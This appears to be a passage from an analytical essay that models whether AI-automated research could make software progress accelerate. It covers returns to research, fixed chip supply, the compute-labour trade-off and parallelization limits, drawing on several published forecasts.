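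*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures efficiency more directly, by the computation needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Prices of openly available models, adjusted for falling hardware prices, imply that this efficiency grew by 1.17 a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew by about 0.86 a year, so the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.36.

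The price data cover few models and a short period, so the paper combines them with three estimates of training efficiency. This lowers the estimates of efficiency growth to 0.92 and r to 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The paper also sets a second condition for progress to accelerate: AI must become able to do the remaining human research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of its simulations, and the rate of efficiency growth adds more uncertainty to this result than all the other inputs together.

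The figure of 1.07 is close to the threshold, and it rests on the assumption that AI researchers need only the chips they run on. Accounting for the computing power their experiments use would lower it.

### A fixed stock of chips

In the weighted formula for research input, I = K^w L^(1−w), K is experiment compute and L is labour. If AI does all the research, L is proportional to A. If the stock of chips is fixed, K is constant, so research input grows only as A^(1−w). Substituting this into the Jones law gives

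(1/A)(dA/dt) ∝ A^(λ(1−w) − β)

The growth rate now rises with A only if λ(1−w) is greater than β, which is the same as

(1−w)r > 1

If compute has a weight of 0.3, r must exceed 1.43 for progress to accelerate. This threshold rises to 2 at a weight of 0.5 and to 3 at a weight of 2/3. Linear programming, with an r of 1.08, would exceed the threshold only if the weight of compute were below 0.07. Vision would exceed it at weights up to about 0.31, and SAT solvers at weights up to about 0.72.

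These comparisons take r from author counts, but if compute is an input, r itself needs a new estimate. In a steady state, the value to compare with one is

(1−w)g_A / (w g_K + (1−w)g_L)

where g_K and g_L are the growth rates of experiment compute and labour. This value is always lower than the simple ratio g_A/g_L as long as compute was growing. Past software progress had help from growing compute, and AI researchers on a fixed set of chips would not have that help.

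Ho and Whitfill's figures for language models show how large the effect can be. With compute given about two thirds of the weight in research input, efficiency grew 0.96 times as fast as that input. Multiplying 0.96 by labour's one-third weight gives 0.32, far below the threshold.

With a λ of 1, each doubling would then take about 64% longer than the last. If the first doubling still took a month, there would be about four in the first year, a 20-fold gain. But getting the first doubling down to a month would be harder than before. Ho and Whitfill estimate that efficiency grows at a rate of 1.1 a year, which means it doubles every 7.6 months. If labour has a weight of only one third, cutting this to one month would take about 430 times as much labour.

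Companies would probably keep buying chips, and more chips allow both more experiments and more AI researchers. In the weighted formula, efficiency would eventually settle at a growth rate of

r g_K / (1 − (1−w)r)

With Ho and Whitfill's growth rate of 1.3 for computing, this is about 1.8 a year. Software would become six times as efficient each year instead of three times, as long as computing kept growing at its recent pace. So even with a value of 0.32, software would progress much faster than it does now, but the progress would not keep accelerating.

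### If software improves tenfold a year

The efficiency growth of 1.1 in that calculation means roughly a threefold gain each year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho gave a higher best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. His estimate includes improvements made after a model's initial training, which the older figure mostly leaves out. The table shows how the value to compare with one changes with the rate of progress and the weight of compute, using the same growth rates for OpenAI's computing (1.3) and staff (0.85).

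| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute ignored | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 1.64 | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| 50-fold | 4.60 | 2.78 | 1.82 | 1.13 |

Each value roughly doubles if efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. The value is then above one if compute has a weight of 0.3 and almost exactly one if the weight is a half. At Ho and Whitfill's own weight of two thirds, efficiency would have to rise about 32-fold a year for the value to reach one.

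Ho doubts that research effort produced all of that tenfold gain. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, even though the two designs are fairly similar. Ho attributes much of the gain to better training data and to innovations that save more at larger scale. Gains from those innovations would run out if the set of chips were fixed.

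Researchers might still find new methods that bring large efficiency gains without larger training runs. Ho thinks this is probably hard, since otherwise people would have found them already. Better data may depend less on the size of training runs, so it could be a way around the limit. Ho leans against a software-driven explosion but gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software gain within a year.

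### Can labour replace compute?

A fixed weight for compute assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between compute and labour. If the true elasticity is higher, plentiful AI researchers can eventually make up for a shortage of chips, and the threshold is again r = 1. If it is lower, the fixed stock of chips caps research input, and progress slows whatever the value of r, as long as ideas get harder to find.

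Whitfill and Wu's two elasticity estimates are on opposite sides of one. The estimate of 2.58 would remove the long-run correction for fixed chips, while an elasticity near zero would rule out the feedback. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers must test ideas at close to the size of the largest systems.

Better software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency halved that amount, the same chips could support twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Research input would double with efficiency, and the threshold would again be r = 1, even if labour could not replace compute at all. But if companies use the efficiency gains to build larger systems, and experiments have to grow with them, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

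Some results carry over from small experiments to large systems. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. They add that plentiful AI labour could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in ever larger systems.

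### How the forecasts allow for fixed chips

Eth and Davidson halve their estimate of r, from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2, to account for fixed hardware. The lower end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the upper end if developers can gain a lot without them, such as by giving a model better instructions or tools. The original range was almost entirely above one, where progress accelerates, but the new range includes values on both sides of that threshold.

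Davidson and Houlden make their adjustments one at a time. After raising the vision estimate from 1.4 to about 4 for new capabilities and for improvements made after training, they reduce it in three steps:

- from 4 to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing
- from 3 to 1.7, because researchers could no longer look for easy gains on ever larger hardware
- from 1.7 to 1.2, because people will have used up some of the best ideas by 2030

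The result is 1.2, close to their starting estimate, but it now depends on five judgements. They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The first reduction is the most debatable. Elsewhere in their model, Davidson and Houlden give compute a weight of one half. If experiment compute had grown as fast as staff, that weight would cut the estimate by half instead of a quarter, and the final value would be about 0.8. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, so growth in compute never allowed more of them. But this defence works only if AI researchers can make up for a shortage of large experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's estimate near zero suggests that they can't.

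Davidson and Houlden use their range to estimate about a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial boost from automation. They also estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. These forecasts depend heavily on the initial boost, which they assume would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. That boost does not require r to be above one.

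A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that today's partly automated research could not yet sustain an acceleration, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

### Limits to working in parallel

All these calculations apply the Jones law to far more researchers than any number in the historical record. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies employ thousands. Under the Jones law, a large enough research team can achieve any rate of progress.

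Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them run more of the tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

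Trammell calls tools of this kind "parallelization technology". Useful research input is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work. In AI research, some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones, and more chips can't shorten that wait. A million AI researchers also need to avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results.

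With a low λ of 0.39, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 31%, no matter how many there already are. The problem is different in Trammell's model, where extra researchers eventually add nothing until the technology for using them improves.

We can write this limit into the Jones law by replacing I with P, the largest research input that people or AI systems can use at once. Suppose each 1% gain in software efficiency raises P by π%. When P is the limit, progress accelerates only if πr is greater than one. This corresponds to Trammell's three cases:

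- If π is at least one, parallelization keeps up with the number of AI researchers and the usual result holds.
- If π is less than one but greater than 1/r, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If π equals 1/r, progress is faster than before automation but only exponential.

When r is near one, the second case requires π to be near one too. If r is 1.08, π would have to be above 0.93, whereas if r is 3.54, π would only have to be above 0.28. An r above one therefore no longer guarantees acceleration on fixed chips, though an r below one still rules it out.

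Trammell does not claim that this limit will prevent or even delay an explosion. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records, so switching from people to AI could greatly increase the number of researchers who can work together. AI researchers' judgement may also improve, which would speed up research even if their number stopped growing. But copies of one model tend to share biases, which makes a large group of them less useful than an equally large group of people with different ideas.

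Nobody has measured π. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. The experimenters would find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how much that size changes.
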